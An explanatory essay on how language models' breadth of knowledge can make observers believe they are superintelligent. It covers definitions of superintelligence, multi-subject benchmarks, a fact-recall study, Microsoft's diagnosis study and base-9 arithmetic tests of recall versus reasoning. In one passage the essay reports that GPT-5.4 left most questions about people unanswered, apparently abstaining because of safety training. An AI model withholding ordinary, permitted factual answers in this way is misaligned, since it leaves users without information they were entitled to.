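# Perceived superintelligence: how breadth of knowledge makes language models look more capable than they are

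## What superintelligence means and how breadth can suggest it

Perceived superintelligence is an observer's belief that a machine greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work, whether or not it does. Ordinary use can produce this belief. Suppose someone spends an afternoon asking a language model whether selling an inherited house will create a tax bill, why influenza vaccines change from year to year, and how convoys affected shipping losses in 1917. The model gives three good answers, each within a minute. Nobody this person knows could have answered more than one of the questions. The person can reasonably infer that the model can handle questions of about that difficulty in tax law, virology and naval history, and probably in other fields, such as soil chemistry. It is much less clear whether they can also infer that the model thinks better than an accountant,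 a virologist or a historian, and would be a better guide to a decision with a lot at stake.

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), nobody can now reliably tell the best models' prose from a person's. The training text includes tax guides, virology papers and naval histories, so one program learns something about each subject.

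Researchers compare models with one another, and with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, mention one about ancient Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone and another about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird. The exam's makers removed every question that a leading model could already answer. Researchers usually test a model on a set of benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that people read the scores as evidence for or against "general" intelligence. But the benchmarks cover abilities less evenly than "general" suggests. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests miss part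 of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

### Definitions of superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The definition covers all intellectual activities, so a machine that beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else would not qualify.

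Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer of the 1960s could already store that many, but he did not regard this as ultraintelligence. Finding the right statement at the right moment was harder, and even if a computer could do that, the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory". A chess program, for example, might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which Good called "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorised openings would be useless but the principles of play would stay the same. In present terms, he wanted to separate recall (producing an answer that was already in the training data or the literature, perhaps reworded) from reasoning (reaching an answer by steps that would still work if the problem changed).

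The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) applied it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a shorter definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under which an intellect must think far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest".

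This definition requires a system to exceed humans by a wide margin and in many fields. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it far exceeds any human only at arithmetic. A person slightly above average at everything doesn't qualify either, because the margin is too small.

The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to it, summarises:

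- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is strongest on tasks that divide into parts. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give the bar: its overall performance, across many very general domains, must vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system. That still keeps today's companies out.
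- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. It need not be faster than people at the things people can do. The usual comparison is the gap between humans and other animals.

Knowing about more subjects than anyone else is not one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. It is still easy to infer superintelligence from great knowledge, and Bostrom himself seems to have come close to doing so. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's book that discusses Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Bostrom argues there that if Watson contained the Library of Congress, it would know far more than any human and think far faster, and would therefore be "(at least) weakly superintelligent". Wilks objected that Watson won largely because it could press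 the buzzer without a human's delay, and that its shallow search techniques involved no understanding of the texts. If Wilks is right, adding the Library of Congress would only have given Watson more text to search.

### Breadth and depth

The two parts of Bostrom's definition reappear as the two axes of a scheme from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grid to replace the single threshold of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks). One axis is performance, or depth, which is how a system compares with humans at a given task. The other is generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's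 English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
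| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

The grid's entries for chatbots are three years old and no longer describe the leading models. The grid itself has held up better, though Morris and colleagues later renamed level 4 "Exceptional". Its bottom row shows why performance and breadth need separate axes. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence better than the world's top scientists can, so it is superhuman but narrow. Superintelligence, in the neighbouring cell, requires the same level of performance over a wide range of tasks.

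A system can also be broad but weak. Morris and colleagues argue that generality counts only when it comes with adequate performance, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They were responding to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because generality is the key property and the chatbots could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages.

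Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues' generality axis had only two values, "narrow" and "general", when systems differ in how many tasks they have mastered and how varied those tasks are.

Simpler definitions are enough for the question of what an observer may infer. Breadth is the number of fields in which a system gives competent answers. Depth is the difficulty of the problems it can reliably solve within one field. Here, a problem is harder when it requires more novelty or more dependent steps, where each step uses the result of the one before. Stating the tax rate on a house sale takes one step, while working out how to pass a family firm to three heirs in two countries takes many, and an early mistake carries through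 to the later steps.

Breadth therefore depends on the standard for "competent". A model might pass at the level of an introductory textbook in three hundred fields, but at the level of a working specialist it would pass in fewer, perhaps slightly fewer and perhaps far fewer. Someone who asks only introductory questions in many fields can't learn how many it would pass at the specialist level. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper about language technology in emergencies, describes how an organisation that needs to reach speakers of other languages may turn to a seemingly superhuman translation system and confuse supporting a language with supporting it well, with potentially dire consequences. The paper also lists superhuman intelligence among the misconceptions about AI, and remarks that recall of specific facts on more than an encyclopedia's worth of topics can feel superhuman even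 to researchers.

Specialists disagree about how much a model's breadth proves. In the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that by reasonable standards current language models already are AGI. They based this on depth as well as breadth. The university's account of the essay, by Erika Johnson, says that it defines both, with breadth meaning abilities across domains such as mathematics, language, science and creative tasks. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that people who make such claims mistake high benchmark scores for real-world flexibility.

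Both sides of that dispute argue about actual capability, which is what a system can do, including on tasks nobody has tried yet. Perceived capability is what an observer believes it can do. Observers can overestimate or underestimate a system, and their own skill affects the error. Good noticed this in chess, where ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so a program that has the routine "might appear imaginative to many observers and even to the programmer".

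"Perceived superintelligence" has no settled technical definition, and here it simply means the belief that a model is superintelligent. The closest established-sounding phrase comes from *Perceived AGI* (2026), which is about whether a chatbot seems to have an inner life. Its framework breaks this down into four "stances" named time, truth, entropy and love. A person could believe that a model has no inner life and still believe that it thinks better than anyone alive.

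### The argument from breadth to deference

An observer might go from seeing three good answers to relying on a model through an argument with five premises, two of which are inferred from earlier ones.

1. The model answers competently in more fields than any person.
2. In people, wide knowledge goes with strong reasoning.
3. So the model probably reasons better than people.
4. The observer cannot check most of the answers.
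5. So the observer defers to the model, even on strategic decisions.

A strategic decision is a rare, costly and hard-to-reverse choice that draws on several fields and whose result depends on how others respond. Going to war and buying a rival company are examples.

Testing the claim about the model's breadth requires a standard of competence and a way of counting fields, since virology could count as its own field or as part of biology. The model should be compared with the best-read individual one can find, because a panel of specialists would be a different and much harder test. The test also needs enough questions in each field to rule out luck. Morris and colleagues left similar questions open in their own scheme, namely which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must master.

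The claim about people is true only if breadth of knowledge and quality of reasoning are correlated across the human population, closely enough that you can infer something about how well a stranger thinks from how much they know. The reason for the correlation also matters, because if people who reason well learn more easily, their knowledge is a sign of their reasoning ability.

Extending the inference from people to the model takes more than those two claims. The link must also hold for a system that acquired its knowledge differently. Riemer and Peter argue that it doesn't for the bar exam, where a good result predicts that a person will be a competent lawyer but shows only that a model can produce correct-looking answers. The link must also hold beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. If Good was right that a person can take in only so many statements in a lifetime, nobody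 knows as much as a model, so we can't examine how such a person reasons. More generally, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence may not form a single scale, so strength in one kind of task need not carry over to another (researchers call this unevenness jaggedness). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. For example, the mathematical proofs that models produced in 2026 are evidence about reasoning that doesn't depend on how many fields the models cover.

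An observer's ability to check answers depends on more than the observer's own education. An accountant who asks about tax, virology and naval history can judge only the tax answer unaided. For the other two, the accountant could look up a source, telephone a specialist, or wait and see whether the advice works. The premise holds only if these methods are unavailable, too slow, or too expensive for most of what people ask. If the answers the accountant can check resemble the others, the accountant can also learn a lot about the rest from a small sample.

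Finally, the claim that people defer to a model is about behaviour, so only evidence of what they do with its advice can establish it. People would have to follow the model because they believe in its reasoning, not just because it is quick and cheap. The habit would also have to carry over from small questions to large ones, since someone who accepts a model's word on a tax deduction might still ignore it on a merger. Morris and colleagues list overtrust among the risks of using AI as a consultant, but they do not measure it. Deferring is not always an error. It becomes overtrust when people give the advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and an executive who dismisses a model that is usually right makes the opposite mistake, undertrust.

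## How much wider than any person a model's knowledge is

It is hard to dispute that a model answers competently in more fields than any one person, and the argument for deferring to models because of their breadth starts from this premise. The premise is weaker than it sounds because people rarely rely on one person for everything. They ask a tax adviser about tax and a doctor about vaccines, and a model that covers more fields than the tax adviser may still be no better on tax.

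### A lifetime's reading

Strange Loop Canon's *LLMs have special intelligence, not general, and that's plenty* estimates how much a very determined person could read. Reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years, comes to about 3.2 billion words, or some 39,000 books of 80,000 words each. The essay gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 books, with a guess that most people manage at best 1% of that. The assumed speed is a little high. Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled earlier studies and put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which would lower the total to 2.5 billion words.

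Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on 300 billion tokens, or about 70 of these reading lifetimes. The companies with the strongest models no longer publish this figure, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, puts it at 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. That is very roughly 27 trillion words, or more than 8,000 lifetimes of reading all day. Someone who reads 1% as much in a lifetime would need more than 800,000 lifetimes.

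Training text includes computer code, near-duplicate pages and the output of earlier models. But the exact assumptions hardly matter, because even if nine tenths of the text were worthless, more than 800 lifetimes of full-time reading would remain.

The arithmetic doesn't measure how much of the text a model can use. Models don't retain everything in their training data, and people learn a lot that nobody has written down, such as how a failing engine sounds. Researchers have to ask a model questions to find out how broad its knowledge is.

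### Exams in many subjects

Researchers usually measure a model's breadth of knowledge with a long exam in many subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced an influential one, MMLU, with four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. GPT-3 got 43.9% right, and non-specialists recruited and paid online got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, but that figure combines many people, each answering in their own subject. No expert sat the whole exam. For subjects where the questions came from real exams, the researchers used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, and where they had no such data they made an educated guess.

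Riemer and Peter say that chatbots now score above 90% on popular tests. On an exam like MMLU, that score would put one model level with the composite expert and far ahead of any real person.

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) shows how people do outside their own fields. Specialists wrote its 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65% right. Similarly qualified people from other subjects got 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-4, got 39%.

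The model's score is now out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had outscored people with doctorates on a subset of the questions, and leading models have since passed 90% on that subset. The human scores are still informative because they show that competence falls off quickly outside a person's own field, so that even a good physicist with a search engine and half an hour does poorly on chemistry questions.

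Humanity's Last Exam was a response to scores like these. It kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. About a year later, in January 2026, Riemer and Peter reported 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 25.3% for GPT-5 and 24.5% for Grok 4. Developers have released stronger models since, so 38.3% is probably a lower bound on what the leading models can score now.

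The questions cover only things that earlier models didn't know, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that a model knows 38% of what experts know. A person wouldn't necessarily do better, since a contributor who can read Palmyrene inscriptions can presumably answer few of the questions about hummingbird anatomy, and fewer of the mathematical ones.

Riemer and Peter think the rise in scores shows only that models have improved at the kind of question the exam contains, partly because developers optimise for it. This is a good objection to treating the exam as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker one to the premise about breadth, which concerns only whether models can answer graduate-level questions in many subjects. The exam's makers similarly wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could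 do research on its own.

### Asking a model for everything it knows

Somebody chose the questions in all of these exams, so a model may know a great deal that the questions don't cover, or answer them well and know little else about the subject. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by giving models the name of something and asking for every fact they knew about it.

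They drew 10,000 article titles at random from Wikipedia, after filtering out those that were too short, ambiguous or uninformative. For each title they collected reference texts, consisting of the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. The model under test returns its facts as three-part statements, for example that a certain person's date of birth is 11 May 1989. Another model then compares the statements with the references in both directions:

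- Precision is the share of the model's statements that the references support.
- Recall is the share of the facts in the references that the model's statements cover. This is the standard term in information retrieval, but "coverage" avoids confusion with recall as the opposite of reasoning.

Suppose a model makes 20 statements about a small railway line and the references support 16 of them, so its precision is 80%. If the references contain 110 facts, which is about the average, and the model's statements cover 22 of them, its coverage is 20%. Giordano and Razniewski rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which here is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.32. A harmonic mean is low if either figure is low, so a model can't get a good score by making only a few safe statements or by making hundreds of wild guesses.

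They ran 20 models on a sample of 500 titles in September and October 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1, 0.452, with 64.0% precision and 34.9% coverage. GPT-5.4 had higher precision, 84.4%, but lower coverage, 26.4%. No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. Stronger models were available by the end of the year, and newer ones may do better. Among OpenAI's models, F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5 scored only 0.165.

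For a separate set of 1,000 titles, 100 in each of ten domains, the results varied a lot:

| Domain | GPT-5.4: precision | GPT-5.4: coverage | DeepSeek V3.2: precision | DeepSeek V3.2: coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | 85.7% | 39.6% | 66.4% | 37.1% |
| Scientific concepts | 84.3% | 29.1% | 59.8% | 35.7% |
| Works of art | 89.3% | 27.7% | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| Locations | 81.6% | 20.7% | 50.5% | 19.2% |
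| People | 81.6% | 13.5% | 35.3% | 12.6% |

Some of this unevenness comes from how often models give an answer. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people and for at most 16 titles in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski suspect it abstained deliberately, perhaps because of its safety training. DeepSeek V3.2 had a different problem, as the references supported only about a third of its statements about people.

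A model's willingness to answer also affects the overall figures. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran at low reasoning effort (a setting for how much it reasons before answering), it left 90 of the 500 titles blank and covered 17.2% of the facts. At high effort it left 15 blank and covered 30.6%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The model was the same, so it could have produced at least some of the facts it left out at low effort. Asking GPT-5.4 for longer lists had less effect, raising its coverage from 20.7% to 27.4% before it levelled off.

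The references are incomplete. Twenty web documents held about 41% of the information that Giordano and Razniewski found in 200, and their checking model agreed with human judges 80% of the time. So the coverage figures are better for comparing models or domains than for estimating what fraction of human knowledge a model has.

The models also know more about famous things. GPT-5.4's coverage was 24% for the most obscure titles and 39% for the best documented. When it did not know, it sometimes invented. In one preliminary run it credited the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, and the references contradicted it on both points. Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 names, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 supplied "facts" about 22 of these, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Anyone who estimates a model's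 breadth by counting the subjects it will talk about is therefore counting some subjects that don't exist. (AA-Omniscience, another benchmark, measures how often models guess when they don't know.)

Nobody gave the test to people, but most would probably do badly. Half of the Wikipedia articles in the main set are about 300 words or shorter, and most people have never heard of most of their subjects. A model that covers a quarter of the facts about a Portuguese branch line does much better than nearly everyone, though probably worse than a Portuguese railway enthusiast.

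### One person, a specialist or a team

The case of the railway enthusiast raises the question of whom to compare the model with. There are three obvious choices: one person who answers in every field, the best specialist in each field, or a team that passes each question to the right specialist. The same model can easily outperform one of these and do worse than another.

Take ten fields, with an exam in each, marked out of 100. The model scores 80 in every exam. There are ten specialists, one per field, and each scores 95 in their own field and 30 in the other nine. (The numbers are invented.)

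| | Average over all ten exams | Score in the specialist's own field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 80 | 80 |
| Any one specialist | 36.5 | 95 |
| Team that always asks the right specialist | 95 | 95 |

The model's average score across the ten fields is 43.5 points higher than every individual's, but the specialist in each field scores higher than the model. Whether the model outperforms human experts therefore depends on whether we compare average scores or scores in a single field.

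A model can also beat specialists' averages more easily as the exam covers more fields. If a specialist scores *s* in their own field and *o* in every other field, their average over *n* fields is (*s* + (*n* − 1)*o*) / *n*, which equals *o* + (*s* − *o*) / *n*. The specialist's advantage in their own field therefore counts for less with each added field. With ten fields, a model needs only 37 in each to beat every specialist's average, and with a hundred it needs 31, barely more than a specialist scores outside their own field.

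The original GPQA scores show the same effect with real people. If its three subjects had equal weight, a typical specialist who scored 65% in their own subject and 34% in the other two would average about 44%. A model that scored 45% in every subject would beat that specialist overall but trail by 20 points in the specialist's own subject. GPT-4, at 39%, was below even the specialist's average. Today's models have passed both the 44% average and the 65% specialist score, at least on GPQA questions, so models don't always lose to the specialist as they do in the invented example. Comparing a model with specialists requires scores for each field, because an average over fields doesn't show who is ahead in any one of them.

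The right comparison depends on the claim. The premise about breadth only requires comparing the model with one person, and the model wins. To be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, it would have to beat the specialists too. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the relevant comparison is with the advice they would otherwise get. A government might have a whole ministry to consult, while a patient in a remote village might have one general practitioner or nobody.

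A team depends on someone knowing which specialist to ask, a weakness the table doesn't show. If the team in the example sends every misdirected question to a specialist who scores 30, it must choose the right specialist about 77% of the time to match the model's score of 80. Choosing correctly is easy for a question about income tax, but much harder for a patient with a fever, a rash and a recent trip abroad, whose illness could belong to any of five departments.

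### Breadth as an ability in itself

Breadth may be a superhuman ability in its own right, even in a model that loses to every specialist. Perhaps the strongest argument for this is that it's often unclear which field a problem belongs to, and some problems need knowledge from two fields whose specialists don't talk to each other.

In the ten-field example, suppose each score is the chance of being right, and a question has two parts from different fields, both of which must be answered correctly. If errors in the two parts are independent, the model succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), while a specialist in one of the two fields, working alone, succeeds 28.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.3). Specialists from both fields working together would do best, at about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), but someone has to bring them together first. Ten fields make 45 possible pairs, and three hundred make 44,850. No institution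 can bring specialists together for every pair, but the model has some knowledge of both fields in each one.

In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two sets of medical articles. One set reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and affects how blood vessels react. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes shuts down in the cold, tended to have viscous blood, platelets that clump readily and vessels that constrict too much. Together, the articles suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Each half of the argument was in print, but the two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, and Swanson found no one who had made the connection.

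Three years later Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a small controlled trial. Fish oil delayed the onset of attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

Swanson reasoned that fish oil changes certain properties of the blood and that those properties matter in Raynaud's, so fish oil may matter in Raynaud's. A specialist in either field could have followed this in a minute, but nobody had read both sets of articles. A model trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading has been trained on an enormous number of such pairs. If the literature contains many more useful connections, a model with broad but only moderately deep knowledge could make discoveries that no specialist would.

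How much this breadth helps depends on what else such discoveries require. A great many pairs of literatures share a middle term, but most of the resulting chains lead to no discovery. Swanson had to recognise that this one was worth pursuing, and it took a trial to find out that he was half right. A model trained on both literatures also may not connect them unless someone asks about the pair. Swanson's case can't be used to check this, because his article and decades of commentary on it are now in the literature too. A model that proposes fish oil for Raynaud's may just be repeating him. Tests with altered problems are designed to remove this kind of confusion.

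### Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis

The best recent evidence that breadth is a practical advantage comes from medicine. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a program that has a language model diagnose a patient step by step. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It got 83% of very hard cases right, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. Microsoft AI announced the work in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

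*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, describes how the test works. It uses 304 hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time. Another language model, with access to the full case file, gives only the information requested. For a test that the original doctors never ran, it makes up a realistic result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal which tests matter. When the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, a further model grades it against the published one.

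MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to needless expense and one checks for consistency. In the preprint, its most accurate version reached 85.5% accuracy, while the 21 physicians averaged 19.9% and the best scored 41%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which came out after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on those.

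The doctors in the preprint had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, because the cases and their answers are online. That restriction is harsh for a comparison of knowledge, and the *Science* study is fairer. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that doctors scored 22% on the hard cases without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search. Access to the literature therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The rest must come from something a library can't supply in the time available, such as knowing what to look up. This fits the GPQA result, where half an hour on the web helped outsiders little.

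Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors must choose between being generalists and specialists. Microsoft's own explanation is that AI doesn't face this trade-off (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). Nori and colleagues write that the systems combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth.

The study supports the claim about range, but its evidence on depth is indirect because no specialists took part. Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, as 박 notes from *TechCrunch*'s coverage. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of the cases, and ask whether the right comparison is with individual physicians or with a whole hospital team. If a generalist would normally refer a patient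 to an oncologist, a test that forbids referral partly measures the effect of not having one available.

Results on more ordinary patients are consistent with this. The system's lead over doctors fell from 47 points on the very hard cases to 33 on typical emergency cases, mostly because the doctors did better on cases closer to their daily work. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study of emergency diagnosis in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but a lack of rare specialists alone does not easily explain a lead of 12 or 33 points on more ordinary cases.

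Breadth also can't explain why the same model did better with one procedure than with another. One of Nori and colleagues' cases involved a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, the OpenAI model o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of investigations. Inside MAI-DxO, o3 considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. It had the same medical knowledge both times but used it differently, and a doctor might benefit from the same five-part routine.

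A comparison with specialists would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give each case to a generalist, a specialist in the relevant field and a specialist in another field. If the relevant specialists also scored around 83%, the system's lead over generalists would come mainly from its range, and it would be useful for replacing a referral. If they scored 50%, the system would have more depth than they do, at least on this kind of case. The scores of specialists working outside their fields would show how much general diagnostic skill contributes.

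However, if researchers send a case to a rheumatologist because the answer is a rheumatic disease, they give the rheumatologist a large hint. To avoid this, they would need a generalist to read the opening sentences and choose a specialist, with the option of a second referral if the first proved wrong. The researchers could then count wrong referrals separately from wrong diagnoses, and see whether the model does better because it knows more than the specialist or because it never has to choose one.

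Even that would leave out most of what doctors do. The *New England Journal* set contains no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital where a doctor with a puzzling case can normally ask a specialist on site. Comparing the system with a lone generalist is already appropriate for a remote clinic with one doctor and no one to refer patients to.

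## Telling recall from reasoning

A model trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading has probably met many of the questions that people put to it, or questions very like them. This makes its correct answers hard to interpret. If someone asks for 27 + 35, a model will answer 62, and it could get there in at least three ways:

- It has a stored answer. The sum appeared in the training text, and the model reproduces it.
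- It has a stored method. This sum never appeared, but thousands of others did, and from them the model learned to add the units, write down the 2, carry the 1 and add the tens.
- It derives the answer. The training text never spelled out the method, but the model has learned what the digits stand for, so it works out that twelve ones make one ten and two ones, and that this ten belongs with the other five.

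The output is 62 each time, so one answer to one problem can't show whether a model recalled or reasoned. As defined earlier, the two differ in what would happen if the problem changed. A stored answer is useless once the numbers change. A stored method works with new numbers but may fail under new rules, while a system that can derive the method can also derive a different one for different rules. These are points on a scale, with many cases between them. A model can also combine them, for example by recalling that 7 + 5 is 12 during a learned procedure.

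Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on altered versions of familiar tasks and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. In their tests, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit additions right. It can't have done this by lookup alone, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and it can hardly have memorised most of the answers.

### Human experts also rely on memory

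One objection is that human experts work from memory too. Accountants remember the rule that applies to a house sale, and chess masters know openings by heart. Chess players have long worried about the role of memory in their game. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a Dutch enthusiast proposed random starting positions as early as 1792, and in 1996 Bobby Fischer proposed the version that players use today, with 960 possible starts. It was designed to reduce the role of memory, but like Good's shuffled back rank, it removes only memorised openings. Players keep everything else they have learned, such as how to win an endgame with an extra pawn.

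I think the objection is right that relying on memory is not a defect by itself. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about familiar tasks. If the question is routine, a recalled answer is as good as a derived one, and quicker.

As with the bar exam, an observer can sometimes infer less from a model's mark than from the same mark earned by a person. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives one reason, which is that exams for humans rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet.

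### Changing the rules of a familiar task

One way to tell a stored answer from a more general method is to keep the task and change its rules, for example by doing arithmetic in another number base. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is written 10 and means nine. In base 10, we add 27 + 35 by starting with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one ten and 2 left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which gives 62.

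Adding the same digits in base 9 takes the same procedure, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. 7 + 5 is still twelve, which is one nine with 3 left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The left column again comes to 6, and the answer is 63. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 in base 9 is twenty-five, 35 is thirty-two, and their sum is fifty-seven, or six nines and three.

Suppose a model answers both questions:

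| Base 10 answer | Base 9 answer | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 (right) | 63 (right) | The model can carry at nine as well as at ten |
| 62 (right) | 62 (wrong) | It ignored the change of base or did not understand it |
| 62 (right) | 53 (wrong) | It noticed the change but lost the carry |
| 52 (wrong) | 63 (right) | It made a slip in base 10, since a stored answer would more likely favour base 10 |
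| 52 (wrong) | 53 (wrong) | It does not carry reliably in either base, so the pair reveals little about recall |

One pair of answers is not enough to support any of these conclusions. The model might have seen the base 9 sum before, or guessed. It might also have converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted back. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) gives transcripts of models adding 66 and 50 in base 7 both directly and by converting to base 10, and the answer is 146 either way.

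Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit addition problems in base 10 and a thousand in base 9, and told it to think step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it understood the notation, they also asked it for the next number after a given one, and it got 90% right in base 9. Misunderstanding the base therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

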